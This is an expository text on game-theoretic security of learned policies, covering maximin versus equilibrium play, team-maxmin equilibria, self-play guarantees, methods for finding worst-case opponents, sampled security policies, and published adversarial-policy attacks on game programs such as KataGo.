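In a two-player zero-sum game, every equilibrium policy is a maximin policy. To prove this, let $(\pi,\sigma)$ be an equilibrium and $u$ the first player's return. The opponent gains whatever the first player loses, so its best response $\sigma$ minimizes the return of $\pi$, and the worst-case return of $\pi$ is $u(\pi,\sigma)$. Since $\pi$ is a best response to $\sigma$, it earns at least as much against $\sigma$ as a maximin policy would. A maximin policy earns at least the security level $v$ against any opponent, so $u(\pi,\sigma) \ge v$. No policy has a worst-case return above $v$, so the worst-case return of $\pi$ is exactly $v$.

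The policy $\sigma$ therefore holds every policy of the first player to at most $v$. If $(\pi',\sigma')$ is another equilibrium, then $\pi'$ earns at least $v$ against $\sigma$ because it is maximin, and at most $v$ because of $\sigma$. Neither side can improve on that by switching, so $(\pi',\sigma)$ is also an equilibrium. Game theorists call this property interchangeability. Conversely, if the game has an equilibrium, a maximin policy forms one with any opponent's policy that minimises the player's best possible return, as Iimura (2024) recalls in *On the team-maxmin equilibria*.

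Two laboratories could therefore solve the same zero-sum game separately and find different equilibria, and their policies would still form an equilibrium when played against each other. Approximate solutions are nearly safe. Kearns and colleagues call a pair of policies ε-Nash if neither player can gain more than ε by changing its policy alone. In a two-player zero-sum game, each policy in such a pair has a shortfall of at most 2ε, because its return within the pair is at most ε below $v$ and the opponent can lower that return by at most another ε.

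### Stag Hunt

The first step of the proof fails in general-sum games, where an opponent's best response need not be its most damaging policy. In the Stag Hunt, a partner's best response to cooperation is to cooperate, but its most damaging reply is to defect. The game has three equilibria in which both players use the same policy:

| Policy of both players | Return in equilibrium | Worst-case return | Shortfall |
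|---|---|---|---|
| Always cooperate | 1 | 0 | 1/4 |
| Cooperate half the time | 1/2 | 1/8 | 1/8 |
| Always defect | 1/4 | 1/4 | 0 |

Only the equilibrium with the lowest return is secure. The equilibria also aren't interchangeable. If one player cooperates, as in the top row, and the other defects, as in the bottom row, the cooperator gets 0 and would do better by defecting.

In any game, a player in equilibrium earns at least its security level, since it could otherwise gain by switching to a maximin policy. But this is only true while the other players keep playing their equilibrium policies. In the Stag Hunt, for example, a player who cooperates gives up a guaranteed payoff of 1/4 for the chance of getting 1.

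### A game where equilibrium adds risk without adding return

In some games, a player takes a risk by playing its equilibrium policy and expects nothing in exchange. Here is one, with the row player's payoff first:

| | Left | Right |
|---|---|---|
| **Top** | 2, 6 | 4, 2 |
| **Bottom** | 6, 0 | 0, 4 |

In every cell, one of the players would gain by switching, so any equilibrium must involve randomising. If the row player chooses top with probability $p$, the column player expects $6p$ from left and $4-2p$ from right, which are equal at $p=1/2$. If the column player chooses left with probability $q$, the row player expects $4-2q$ from top and $6q$ from bottom, which are equal at $q=1/2$. In the only equilibrium, both players mix evenly, and each expects a payoff of 3.

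The row player's return from several policies shows the problem:

| Row player's policy | Column plays left | Column plays right | Worst case |
|---|---|---|---|
| Equilibrium: top 1/2, bottom 1/2 | 4 | 2 | 2 |
| Maximin: top 3/4, bottom 1/4 | 3 | 3 | 3 |

The equilibrium mix earns 3 only if the column player also mixes evenly, while the maximin mix earns 3 whatever the column player does. The two mixes differ because the row player's equilibrium probabilities depend only on the column player's payoffs. They make the column player indifferent between left and right without protecting the row player. In a zero-sum game, the column player's payoffs are the negatives of the row player's, so making the column player indifferent also makes the row player's expected payoff the same against either action.

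Game theorists have long disagreed about what to do in such games. *Maximin equilibrium* (Ismail, 2014) reports that Harsanyi argued in 1966 for playing maximin whenever it guarantees the equilibrium payoff. According to Ismail, Aumann and Maschler did not know what to recommend in *Some thoughts on the minimax principle* (1972) but found maximin preferable. They did not advocate maximin in general, since their paper gives examples meant to cast doubt on it even in zero-sum games with several moves.

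The case for maximin is strong in the game above because the maximin mix earns 3 whatever the column player does. If the column player mixes evenly, every row policy earns 3, so the row player loses nothing by using the maximin mix.

The case for equilibrium is that players who expect each other to play maximin have a reason to deviate from it. The column player's maximin policy is to choose left with probability 1/4, which also guarantees 3. But a column player who expects top with probability 3/4 can earn 4.5 on average by choosing left, and a row player who expects left with probability 1/4 can earn 3.5 on average by choosing top. If both do so, the row player gets 2. Maximin play is therefore a poor prediction of how two well-informed players will behave, whereas neither has a reason to leave the equilibrium. A row player who sticks to maximin is still guaranteed 3.

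Ismail raises a different difficulty by adding a self-destructive action he calls "trick". A player who uses it gets 0, and an opponent who does not use it gets −ε, for some small ε. With this action added to the game above, the old maximin mixes no longer guarantee 3, because the other player could use the trick. The security level drops to 0, and the maximin policy is to use the trick, so two maximin players get 0 each. The equilibrium worth 3 to each player remains an equilibrium, because a player who switched to the trick would get 0 instead of 3.

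A threat that no self-interested opponent would carry out has completely changed the maximin policy. Ismail proposes judging agreements between players by their worst case, counting only departures that benefit the player who departs. This would rule out the trick as a reply to the old maximin mixes, but would also remove the guarantee against an opponent who wants to do harm.

Morgan and Sefton (2002), in *An experimental investigation of unprofitable games*, had people play two games where maximin policies guarantee the equilibrium payoff without forming an equilibrium. Neither equilibrium nor maximin accounted for more than 53% of choices in either game. A player in such games therefore can't count on its opponent to play its part of the equilibrium, or to play maximin instead.

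### Two opponents and one player

With three or more players, equilibrium policies can be insecure even in zero-sum games. Farina (2021), in *Correlated strategies and team coordination*, analyses a game where a player and two opponents each secretly choose heads or tails. If all three match, the player loses 1, which the opponents share. Otherwise nobody gains or loses.

Suppose the player always chooses tails and both opponents always choose heads. The player loses nothing. An opponent who switches to tails alone gains nothing, because the other opponent still chooses heads. So this is an equilibrium. But if both opponents switch to tails, the player loses 1 every time. A Nash equilibrium doesn't rule this out, because its definition considers only one player changing policy at a time.

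The player can do better by mixing evenly. If it chooses heads with probability $z$, opponents who know $z$ can both choose the likelier side and match the player's choice with probability $\max(z,1-z)$. This probability is smallest at $z=1/2$, so the security level is −1/2.

The opponents can't do the same amount of damage if they must commit first and randomise independently. Let them choose heads with probabilities $x$ and $y$. The player then replies with the side on which they are less likely to meet, and loses

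$$\min\{xy,\;(1-x)(1-y)\}.$$

The two numbers in the braces multiply to $x(1-x)\,y(1-y)$, which is at most 1/16, so the smaller of them is at most 1/4. The opponents achieve 1/4 when each mixes evenly.

| | Player commits first | Opponents commit first |
|---|---|---|
| **Opponents randomise independently** | −1/2 | −1/4 |
| **Opponents share a coin flip** | −1/2 | −1/2 |

If the opponents share a coin flip, they can both choose heads or both choose tails with equal probability, so the player loses half the time whichever side it picks.

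The minimax theorem guarantees the same value for both orders of play only if each side can average its policies. A single opponent can always do this by flipping a coin to choose between two policies, which is itself a policy it can play. Two independent opponents can't always average their joint policies. Averaging "both heads" and "both tails" would make them match every time, but if each flips its own coin, they match only half the time.

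A shared coin makes no difference when the player commits first, because opponents who know the player's policy don't need to randomise. But Farina notes that team members who can talk privately throughout the game are effectively a single player, so in poker they could share what they know about their cards and do more harm than they could with a plan made in advance.

A player that counts on losing only 1/4 thus assumes that its opponents commit before it does and share no source of randomness. The second assumption is hard to ensure when the opponents are programs. Farina points out that a shared clock is enough, since the programs can seed their random number generators with the time and draw the same plan without exchanging a message.

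### Team-maxmin equilibrium

von Stengel and Koller (1997), in *Team-Maxmin Equilibria*, studied the best that independent opponents can do together. In their model, a team whose members all receive the same payoff faces one adversary. The members can agree on their policies beforehand but must randomise separately. A team-maxmin profile is the set of independent policies that gives the team its highest worst-case return:

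$$\max_{x_1,\ldots,x_k}\;\min_{y}\;u_{\text{team}}(x_1,\ldots,x_k,y).$$

They proved that every such profile is part of a Nash equilibrium, called a team-maxmin equilibrium, and that no other equilibrium gives the team a higher payoff. Iimura's proof shows why the adversary always has a reply that completes the equilibrium. If it had none, the members could each change strategy so that the effects of their changes, measured separately and added up, raised the team's guaranteed payoff. If they all made very small changes in those directions at once, the interactions between the changes would be negligible and the guarantee would rise, which is impossible if it was already the highest available.

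In the penny game, the two opponents are the team and the player is the adversary. In the team-maxmin equilibrium, all three mix evenly and the player loses 1/4 on average. The player would lose 1/4 against evenly mixing opponents whatever it did, but if it chose heads more often than tails, an opponent could gain by doing the same. The player must therefore also mix evenly for the policies to form an equilibrium. This even mix is a maximin policy for the player, but it guarantees only −1/2, rather than the equilibrium payoff of −1/4, because the opponents could still switch together.

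Basilico, Celli and colleagues (2016) prove in *Team–maxmin equilibrium* that a team's worst equilibrium can be arbitrarily worse for it than its team-maxmin equilibrium. In the penny game, for example, the team gets 0 when it always shows heads and the adversary shows tails, but 1/4 when everyone mixes. They also show that sharing random choices can multiply a team's guaranteed payoff by up to $m^{n-2}$, where $n$ is the number of players including the adversary, $m$ is the number of actions each has, and payoffs run from 0 to 1. The penny game reaches its limit of $2^{1}=2$, since sharing random choices raises the guaranteed payoff from 1/4 to 1/2. With five players and ten actions each, the limit would be 1,000.

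Finding the team's best independent policies is also computationally hard, because the calculation multiplies the members' probabilities together and so is no longer a linear program. A linear program can still find the player's own maximin policy, with one constraint for each combination of the opponents' actions, but the number of combinations grows exponentially with the number of opponents.

Real opponents who act as a team may not share a payoff. *Considering the Difference in Utility Functions of Team Players in Adversarial Team Games* (2025) shows that an equilibrium computed as if they did can be unstable, because a member may prefer to deviate from the team's plan. A worst-case calculation over all joint policies ignores that possibility, so it can overstate the danger from such opponents.

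### When self-play gives a guarantee

In self-play, a program learns by playing copies of itself. Many self-play methods use no-regret algorithms, which ensure that a player's average return in training approaches what the best single fixed policy would have earned against the same sequence of opponents. In two-player zero-sum games, the players' average policies then approach an equilibrium, and so become secure. MacQueen and Wright (2023), in *Guarantees for Self-Play in Multiplayer Games via Polymatrix Decomposability*, explain two ways this can fail in other games.

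Equilibrium policies from different training runs may do poorly together. In a game that gives both players 1 point if they choose the same action and 0 otherwise, one run may settle on action *a* and another on *b*. Each policy is optimal with its training partner, but policies from the two runs score 0 when paired.

The players may also come to depend on a shared history. Suppose both players alternate between *a* and *b* in step during training, earning 1 every round. A developer who then extracts one player's policy as "half *a*, half *b*" loses the timing, and the policy earns 1/2 against any new partner. In general, no-regret self-play leads to coordinated patterns of play, and the separate policies extracted from such a pattern need not form an equilibrium even with each other.

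MacQueen and Wright measure the damage by a policy's vulnerability, the expected return when all players use the extracted policies minus the policy's worst-case return against new opponents. Shortfall is the security level minus that same worst-case return. When both players cooperate in the Stag Hunt, each has a vulnerability of 1 and a shortfall of 1/4. The player who mixes evenly in the penny game has a vulnerability of 1/4 but a shortfall of zero.

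They prove a guarantee for some polymatrix games, in which a player's payoff is the sum of its payoffs from a two-player game with each of the others. If the two players' payoffs in each of these games add up to a constant, no-regret self-play leads to a Nash equilibrium, but the equilibrium may still be insecure.

In one three-player example, the first player can relax or defend, and each of the other two can attack either the first player or the other attacker. When the two attackers target each other, their attacks cancel out and the first player can safely relax. Neither attacker gains by switching alone to attack the relaxed player, because it would win β there but lose β by leaving itself open to the other attacker. This is an equilibrium, but if both attackers switch together, the relaxed player loses 2β, whereas defending would have guaranteed it 0.

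The missing condition is that an equilibrium of the whole game should also be close to an equilibrium in every pairwise game. If no player can gain more than γ by switching strategies in any single pairwise game, then with $n$ players the vulnerability is at most $(n-1)\gamma$. Coordinating doesn't help the opponents, because each affects the player only through its own pairwise game, so the worst case is the sum of the separate worst cases. In the example, γ is β and there are two opponents, so the bound equals the actual loss of 2β.

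Few games split up exactly, so MacQueen and Wright extend the bound to games whose payoffs differ by at most δ from those of a game that does. This loosens the bound by another 2δ. They also prove a version that restricts the opponents to policies learned by self-play, so only the part of the game those policies reach has to split up well.

MacQueen and Wright tested this version on a three-player form of Leduc poker, using policies from CFR+. The estimates averaged 0.009 for δ and 0.004 for γ, and the resulting bounds were on average about two and a half times the measured vulnerability. They measured vulnerability only against other policies learned by CFR+, so the result does not show how the policies would fare against two opponents trying to hurt them. They conjecture that a similar structure explains why programs trained by self-play have beaten professionals at multiplayer Texas hold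 'em without any theoretical guarantee, but that game is too large for them to check directly. In a toy version of Hanabi, a cooperative card game where self-play policies are highly vulnerable to unfamiliar partners, both δ and γ were much higher.

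## How is the worst opponent found for a learned policy?

Once a policy stops learning, whoever plays against it faces a single-agent problem. The policy's moves become part of the environment, like dice with fixed odds, and the opponent only has to find the best way to act in that environment. This is much easier than finding a maximin policy, where both sides can still change. In a zero-sum Markov game, if the frozen policy $\pi$ depends only on the current state, its opponent faces the transition probabilities

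$$P_\pi(s'\mid s,o)=\sum_a \pi(a\mid s)\,P(s'\mid s,a,o)$$

and earns whatever $\pi$ loses. Any method for single-agent problems will do, from backward induction to ordinary Q-learning. If $\pi$ remembers earlier moves, the state has to include what it remembers. In card games, the opponent also has to allow for the cards it can't see.

### An honest player in Kuhn poker

Kuhn poker is small enough to work out by hand. The deck is a jack, a queen and a king. Two players each put one chip into the pot and receive one card, and the third card stays hidden. The first player checks or bets one more chip. After a bet, the second player folds, giving up the pot, or calls by matching the bet. After a check, the second player can check too, which ends the hand, or bet, in which case the first player folds or calls. If nobody folds, the higher card wins the pot. A player wins or loses 2 chips if someone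 calls a bet, and 1 otherwise.

The security level for the first player is −1/18. One policy that reaches it is to check with every card, then call a bet always with the king, one time in three with the queen and never with the jack. Against this policy, an opponent with the king does best by betting, which wins 7/6 on average. With the queen, its best action is to check, which averages 0. With the jack, it loses 1 on average whether it bets or checks. The three cards are equally likely, so the first player's worst-case return is (−7/6 + 0 + 1)/3 = −1/18. No policy can guarantee more, because the second player can keep the first player's average return from exceeding −1/18. To do this, the second player bets after a check always with the king and one time in three with the jack, and calls a bet always with the king and one time in three with the queen.

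An honest first player bets only with the king and folds the other cards to any bet. The table lists this player's return for each deal against an honest opponent, who bets or calls only with the king, and against the worst opponent.

| First player's card | Second player's card | Honest opponent | Worst opponent |
|---|---|---|---|
| King | Queen | 1 | 1 |
| King | Jack | 1 | 1 |
| Queen | King | −1 | −1 |
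| Queen | Jack | 1 | −1 |
| Jack | King | −1 | −1 |
| Jack | Queen | −1 | −1 |
| **Average** | | **0** | **−1/3** |

Against honest opponents, this player scores above the security level and seems to play well. The worst opponent bets after every check and calls only with the king. Against it, the honest player averages −1/3, so the shortfall is −1/18 + 1/3 = 5/18. All the damage comes from one deal, in which the opponent bluffs with the jack and the honest player folds the queen. An evaluation against opponents who never bluff would not detect this weakness.

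### Exact best responses

The same calculation works for any game small enough to store. It starts with the opponent's last decisions and works backward. For each situation the opponent can be in, it weights each hand the frozen policy might hold by the probability that the deal and the policy's moves lead to that situation with that hand. It then chooses the action with the highest weighted average payoff for the opponent.

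The averages are trivial against the honest player, because a bet reveals the king. Suppose the player also bluffs with the jack with probability $b$. An opponent who holds the queen and sees a bet faces the king with weight 1 and the jack with weight $b$. Calling loses 2 to the king and wins 2 from the jack, for a weighted total of $2b-2$. Folding loses 1 either way, for a weighted total of $-(1+b)$. Calling is better when $b$ is above 1/3.

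The opponent must choose the same action whichever of the two possible cards is hidden. The opponent computed by plain backward induction broke this rule in the earlier bluffing game. If the opponent follows the rule, one pass through the game tree gives the exact worst-case return. The tree for Kuhn poker has 30 endings, five for each of the six deals.

Linear programming gives the same answer and can also find the maximin policy. The program for the earlier bluffing game had a constraint for each of the opponent's complete plans. In Kuhn poker, the second player can be in six situations (three cards, each after a check or a bet) with two actions in each. That makes 2⁶ = 64 plans, and the number doubles with every further situation. The sequence form avoids this growth by describing a policy with a weight for each sequence of the player's own actions, equal to the product of those actions'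 probabilities. Each player in Kuhn poker has only 12 such sequences, plus the empty one, whose weight is 1.

The expected return is then a sum over the endings of the payoff times the chance of the deal times one weight from each player. It is linear in either player's weights when the other's are fixed. If $x$ holds the player's weights and $A$ the payoffs multiplied by the chances of the deals, the program is

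$$\text{maximise } q_0\quad\text{subject to}\quad Ex=e,\;\; x\ge 0,\;\; F^{\top}q\le A^{\top}x.$$

The equations $Ex=e$ require the weights in each situation to add up to the weight of the sequence that led there, and $F$ encodes the same constraints for the opponent. The vector $q$ has an entry for each of the opponent's situations, and its first entry, $q_0$, is the return the player secures in the whole game. Solving the program with $x$ fixed at a frozen policy gives that policy's worst-case return, while leaving $x$ free gives a maximin policy and the security level. The method requires players who never forget what they have seen or done, and the program is still about as large as the game tree.

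### Exploiters for larger games

Full-sized games have too many positions for either calculation, so researchers look for a damaging opponent instead of the most damaging one. In poker, local best response does this with little computation. At each turn, the exploiter works out how likely each hidden hand is, given how the frozen policy has played so far. It accounts for the chance that a bet makes the policy fold immediately, but otherwise assumes that both players will check or call for the rest of the hand. It then takes the action that looks best under these assumptions.

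In Kuhn poker, local best response is exact for the second player, who acts only once. For the first player, it can miss a trap, which means checking a strong hand to draw a bet. Suppose the frozen policy is the worst opponent from the table above, which bets after every check and calls only with the king. An exploiter who holds the king earns 1 by betting. Local best response also values checking at 1, because it assumes that both players will check, but checking is worth 2, because the policy will bet and the exploiter can call.

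A search-based exploiter can find such traps by simulating several moves ahead against the frozen policy. Timbers and colleagues combined this kind of search with neural networks that learn which moves are worth examining. An exploiter can also learn entirely by playing, without search.

In *Beyond Reasoning*, Dewey, Botyánszki and colleagues (2025) looked for the worst opponent of Solly, a program they had trained by self-play on a small form of Liar's Poker. Each player holds three hidden digits from 1 to 3, and players make rising bids on how often a digit appears across all hands. If every other player challenges a bid, the bidder may rebid once or end the round. When the round ends, the bidder wins one unit from each opponent if the bid was right and pays each of them one unit if it was wrong.

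The exploiter was a small neural network trained by deep Q-learning, which replaces Q-learning's table with a network. In the three-player game, one exploiter trained for a million steps against two frozen copies of Solly. Dewey and colleagues trained a separate exploiter for each seat and found no material difference between the seats. The exploiters earned about 1.0 per round against a version of Solly with 10,000 steps of training, but about 0.25 against later versions. An exploiter that won every round with a successful bid would earn 2 per round.

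In the three-player game, the exploiter wins 0.25 from two copies of Solly, which lose 0.125 each on average, so 0.25 is not Solly's shortfall. Two exploiters working together might take much more from a single copy, but Dewey and colleagues did not train such a pair.

The two-player result is easier to interpret. Solly won 44% of 1,000 hands against an exploiter and lost 0.12 units a hand, with a standard error of 0.03. If the players took each seat equally often, the security level would be zero by symmetry, and the shortfall would be about 0.12 or more. Experienced human players won only 0.04 units a hand from Solly in the same game, but they played 100 hands and the standard error was 0.10, so their matches were too short to reveal a weakness of this size.

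### Why a failed attack proves little

For any exploiter $\hat\sigma$, however it was found,

$$v-u(\pi,\hat\sigma)\;\le\; v-\min_{\sigma}u(\pi,\sigma)=\text{shortfall}(\pi),$$

because the worst opponent does at least as much damage as $\hat\sigma$. A trained exploiter therefore gives a lower bound on the shortfall, apart from sampling error. If the exploiter wins heavily, the policy is certainly weak. But if it wins nothing, the policy may be secure, or the exploiter may have missed the weakness. Dewey and colleagues describe their own score as a lower bound for this reason.

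Weaknesses can be very hard to find by chance. In *Multi-agent imitation learning with function approximation*, Viano, Freihaut and colleagues (2026) built a chain-shaped game in which an opponent can do damage only after a particular sequence of moves, each with two options. They say a player who moves at random needs 128 attempts on average. If an attack takes eight exact moves with seven options each, a random player needs an average of 7⁸ attempts, or about 5.8 million. Trained exploiters have beaten even Go programs stronger than any human, so a policy with a long record of wins can still have a weakness.

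Viano and colleagues also tested policies for Connect Four, where players drop pieces into seven columns and try to line up four. With perfect play, the first player always wins. They used behavioural cloning, training a network to copy the first player's moves in games between perfect players. Perfect opponents never make certain moves, so the training data contains no answers to them. The board has about four trillion possible positions, too many to compute an exact best response to the network.

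They therefore wrote an opponent to exploit this gap. It uses a solver, a program that can determine which player would win from any position with perfect play. While its position is theoretically lost, the opponent picks at random among inferior moves, excluding those that would allow an immediate defeat. This takes the game into positions the network has probably not seen. Once a mistake by the network gives the opponent a winning position, it switches to perfect play. An ordinary solver in a lost position would only try to delay defeat, and the network may be able to handle that.

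The team compared the plain clone with one trained on a wider set of positions. They collected these positions by having the perfect player face a learning opponent that was rewarded for reaching unfamiliar ones, and they recorded the perfect player's replies.

| Opponent | Wins by plain clone | Wins by clone with wider data |
|---|---|---|
| Forces unfamiliar positions | 0% | 21% |
| Solver with the least noise added | 0% | 32% |
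| Solver with moderate noise | 21% | 81% |
| Solver with the most noise | 54% | 97% |

If a win scores 1 and a loss scores −1, the first player's security level in Connect Four is 1. The better clone wins 21% of its games against the opponent in the top row, so it returns at most 0.21 and its shortfall is at least 0.79. A developer who tested this clone only against the noisiest solver would have seen a 97% win rate. The top-row opponent does not adapt to the policy it plays against, so an exploiter trained against this clone might reveal a larger shortfall.

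### Choices that change the estimate

Two teams can attack the same policy and report very different shortfalls, partly because they have different access to it. Computing an exact best response requires every probability in the policy, while Solly's exploiter only saw how Solly played. More access makes weaknesses easier to find, but the exploiter still must not see hidden cards or random draws.

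The search's success also depends on compute and on where the exploiter starts. An untrained exploiter loses nearly every game against a strong Connect Four program, so it receives almost the same reward whatever it does. It will learn faster if it starts as a copy of that program or first plays weaker versions of it. Dewey and colleagues tried an exploiter with hidden layers four times as large and found no higher score. This suggests that network size was not the limit, but longer training or another algorithm might still have raised the score.

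Separate training runs can get stuck in different places, so it makes sense to train several exploiters and keep the best. Each exploiter's true average winnings are a lower bound on what the worst opponent could win, and so is the highest of these averages. But test results are noisy, and choosing the highest result favours exploiters that were lucky in the test. Suppose ten exploiters all break even against a policy, and each is tested over 1,000 hands with a standard error of 0.03, as in the Solly matches. The best of the ten will appear to win about 0.046 a hand on average. Testing the chosen exploiter again on fresh hands removes this bias.

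Many programs also search before they move, so the search is part of the policy under test. *Modular Discovery of General Game-Playing Algorithms with Large Language Models* measured how search affects exploitability by computing exact best responses in Kuhn poker, Leduc poker and Liar's dice. The programs it tested choose moves by simulating possible continuations. In Leduc poker, a search routine that a language model had improved over many rounds of edits was less exploitable with 100 simulations per move than a standard routine with 1,000.

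More sophisticated search can also make a program less secure. In the same experiments, adding a component that guesses the opponent's hidden cards from its actions raised exploitability from 0.91 to 1.21 in Leduc poker and from 0.47 to 0.57 in Liar's dice. According to the paper, a hostile opponent can act deceptively to make these guesses wrong. An exploitability estimate for a policy without search therefore doesn't apply to the same policy with search, or vice versa.

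### What papers mean by exploitability

Even exact calculations of "exploitability" can give different numbers, because papers define the term differently. A third definition, besides the two described earlier, is the Nash gap, which Viano and colleagues use. It is the most that either player could gain by changing policy while the other player's policy stays the same. For example, the two honest Kuhn players both average 0 against each other. The second player gains 1/3 by switching to the worst opponent in the table above. The first player gains 1/6 by betting with the jack as well as the king, because the honest second player folds the queen.

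| Quantity | Calculation | Value |
|---|---|---|
| First player's shortfall | −1/18 + 1/3 | 5/18 |
| Second player's shortfall | 1/18 + 1/6 | 2/9 |
| Nash gap, the larger gain | max(1/3, 1/6) | 1/3 |
| NashConv, the sum of the gains | 1/3 + 1/6 | 1/2 |
| Average gain | (1/3 + 1/6)/2 | 1/4 |

The two gains add up to the same total as the two shortfalls, but the Nash gap matches neither player's shortfall, and it depends on the other player's policy. If the honest first player faces its worst opponent, the second player can't gain by switching policy, but the first could gain 5/6. The Nash gap rises to 5/6, although the honest policy and its shortfall have not changed.

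In general-sum games, the gain from deviating measures an opponent's incentive to deviate, which may be unrelated to the harm the victim would suffer. In the Stag Hunt, an exploiter trained to maximise its own reward against a cooperator would learn to cooperate, so its developers would find no weakness. To look for deliberate harm, they have to reward the exploiter for lowering the victim's return, even when this also lowers its own.

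In *Mean-Field Diffuser*, Li, Wang and Jin (2026) measure exploitability in games with up to 10,000 agents. Exploitability here is the most that one agent could gain by leaving a policy that all the others follow. A policy with low exploitability is nearly an equilibrium, but not necessarily secure. They train exploiters with three methods and report the highest gain, which they describe as a tight lower bound on exploitability.

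With 10,000 agents, Li and colleagues report values below 0.02 in two games and below 0.05 in a battle between two teams. These values are hard to interpret because they are the gain from switching policy divided by $r_{\max}H/(1-\gamma)$, where $r_{\max}$ is the largest reward in a step and $H$ is the number of steps planned ahead. If rewards lie between $-r_{\max}$ and $r_{\max}$, switching policy can gain at most $2r_{\max}/(1-\gamma)$ in discounted return, so the scaled value can't exceed $2/H$. In the battle game $H$ is 100, so the maximum is 0.02, and every policy would score below 0.05 unless the team calculation used a different scale from the printed formula.

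### Sampled security policies

A developer can't tell from a failed attack how likely a worse result is. *Randomized Sampling for Large Zero-Sum Games*, by Bopardikar, Borri and colleagues, can quantify this risk because it assumes a weaker opponent. The paper supposes that the game is too large for the opponent to examine in full, so the opponent also draws a random sample of its possible policies. It may play any policy in the sample or any mixture of them, chosen by any method.

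Suppose that the opponent draws 10 policies. To test a frozen policy, its owner draws 990 from the same distribution and records the worst return among them. All 1,000 draws are alike, so the most damaging one is equally likely to be any of them. The chance that it is among the opponent's 10 is 10/1,000, or 1%. In the other 99% of cases, nothing in the opponent's sample does more damage than the owner has already seen, and mixing those policies can't do more damage either. The recorded worst return therefore holds with 99% confidence. In general, if the opponent draws at most $n$ policies, confidence $1-\delta$ requires

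$$\left\lceil \tfrac{1}{\delta}-1\right\rceil n$$

test policies. The size of the game doesn't appear in the formula.

The 99% is an average over the owner's luck in drawing the test policies. An owner who drew mild ones, and then used the policy against many new opponents, could be surprised far more often than 1% of the time. Bopardikar and colleagues show that $\lceil \tfrac{1}{\delta}\ln\tfrac{1}{\beta}\rceil\, n$ test policies keep the chance of such an unlucky draw to at most $\beta$. For $\delta=0.01$, $\beta=0.00001$ and $n=10$, this is 11,520 test policies.

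The same approach can produce a policy as well as test one. The player samples $m$ of its own policies and a larger number of the opponent's, solves the small matrix game between them, and plays the resulting maximin policy, which Bopardikar and colleagues call a sampled security policy. To have 99% confidence in the value of the small game, a player with 10 policies needs 10,990 opposing policies, compared with 990 to test a policy chosen beforehand. The player needs more because it has fitted its policy to the sampled opponents, which makes them look less dangerous than new opponents would be.

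The example is a game of hide-and-seek in which one player hides a treasure at one of ten points and the other visits the points in some order until it finds the treasure. The hider wants the journey to be long. The searcher has 10! = 3,628,800 possible routes. With the stricter guarantee and the same settings as above, the hider needs to sample 36,690 of them, or about 1%. The hider can also compute a policy from fewer routes and then test it on a separate sample. In the experiments, this greatly reduced computation and shortened the guaranteed journey only slightly.

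The guarantee doesn't cover opponents who search for weaknesses instead of sampling policies at random. In the earlier example, a weakness takes eight exact moves to reach, with seven options at each, so a sample of 990 random opponents has about one chance in 5,800 of including one that finds it. The guarantee is still correct, because an opponent who draws 10 random policies will almost certainly miss the weakness too. But a trained exploiter might find it and use it in every game.

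Bopardikar and colleagues extend their results to opponents who sample from a different distribution than the player. They define a mismatch factor $\mu$, an upper bound on how many times more likely the opponent's draws are than the player's to break a claimed guarantee. The player needs about $\mu$ times as many samples to keep the same guarantee. With the original number, the permitted failure rate rises from $\delta$ to about $\mu\delta$, so at $\delta=0.01$ a factor of 100 leaves no guarantee. If an exploiter always plays an attack that random sampling finds once in millions of draws, $\mu$ is in the millions.

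Underestimating how many policies the opponent examines has a similar effect. If the opponent in the testing example draws 1,000 policies instead of 10, the chance that its sample contains the most damaging policy rises from 1% to 1,000/1,990, or about 50%.

If a player knows that one opposing policy is at least as good for the opponent as another in every case, the player can sample the better one more often and the worse one less often without needing a larger sample. This makes the test harder in ways the player already knows about, but it does not protect against an attack that nobody has found.

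## Do strong learned policies withstand opponents trained to beat them?

In most published tests, strong learned policies do not withstand opponents trained to beat them. Policies that beat nearly all their usual opponents have lost most of their games to these exploiters, which were trained with a fraction of the computation used to train the policies. The main evidence comes from experiments from 2024 or earlier with simulated robots, the board game Go and the video game Street Fighter.

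### From simulated robots to Go

Gleave, Dennis and colleagues reported the first such attack in *Adversarial Policies* (2020). They froze policies that another team had trained by self-play to control simulated robots in two-player zero-sum games, then trained exploiters against them. An exploiter could influence its victim only through its own movements. *Reducing Exploitability with Population Based Training* (Czempin and Gleave, 2022) reports that the exploiters needed only 3% as many timesteps as the original self-play. In one game, an exploiter that was supposed to block the other robot's way fell over and curled into a ball. This would be a weak strategy against most opponents, but it destabilised the victim.

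Gleave's team then trained the victim further against its exploiter. The retrained victim withstood that exploiter but lost to a new one trained against it in the same way. It also did worse than before against its original, ordinary opponent.

These robots performed below human level, so the attacks might have worked only because the victims were poor players. Wang and colleagues removed that doubt in *Adversarial Policies Beat Superhuman Go AIs* (2023) by attacking KataGo, the strongest open-source Go program. KataGo's neural network suggests moves and estimates who is winning. The program then searches possible continuations before it moves. Its developers measure the amount of search in visits, and a late 2023 version plays at a superhuman level with only about 64 visits per move.

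*Can Go AIs Be Adversarially Robust?* (Tseng, McLean and colleagues, 2024) reports that Wang's exploiter won 97% of its games against a 2022 version of KataGo when KataGo used 4,096 visits, and still won 72% when KataGo used ten million. Training the exploiter took 10% as much compute as training KataGo. Amateurs can beat the exploiter, but it beats KataGo by steering the game towards certain ring-shaped groups of stones that KataGo misjudges. This "cyclic" attack also works against several other superhuman Go programs.

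Win rates like these give a lower bound on the shortfall. If a win scores 1, a loss scores −1, and the players take each colour equally often, the security level is zero. When an exploiter wins a fraction $q$ of its games, the victim's return is $1-2q$, so its shortfall is at least $2q-1$. For KataGo at 4,096 visits, this bound is 0.94 out of a possible 1. A win rate below one half gives no positive bound, because a maximin policy may also lose up to half its games.

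### Three attempts to defend a Go program

KataGo's developer responded with adversarial training, which trains a program on examples of the attacks it should resist. From December 2022, 0.08% of KataGo's self-play games began from hand-written positions based on the cyclic attack, and the share later grew to a few tenths of a percent. The defended program never lost to the original exploiter, but Tseng and colleagues then retrained the exploiter against it. According to their paper's abstract, retraining raised the exploiter's win rate to 92% and used 8% of the compute that had gone into the defence.

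The summary reports the 92% without the amount of search behind it, which affects the win rate. A retrained exploiter won 75% of games against KataGo's May 2024 version at 4,096 visits and 56% at 65,536. Its training used 9% as much compute as KataGo's in total, but most of that went into the earlier exploiters it was built on. The final round of retraining took 293 GPU-days, or 0.7% of KataGo's 41,511. An attacker who already has last year's exploiter can therefore update it with far less compute than KataGo's training took.

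For the second defence, Tseng and colleagues ran nine rounds of attack and defence. In each round, the program first trained by playing 18% of its games against the latest exploiter and the rest against itself. The exploiter then trained against the improved program. By the end, the program lost only a few percent of its games to the exploiters it had trained against, as long as it searched at least a little.

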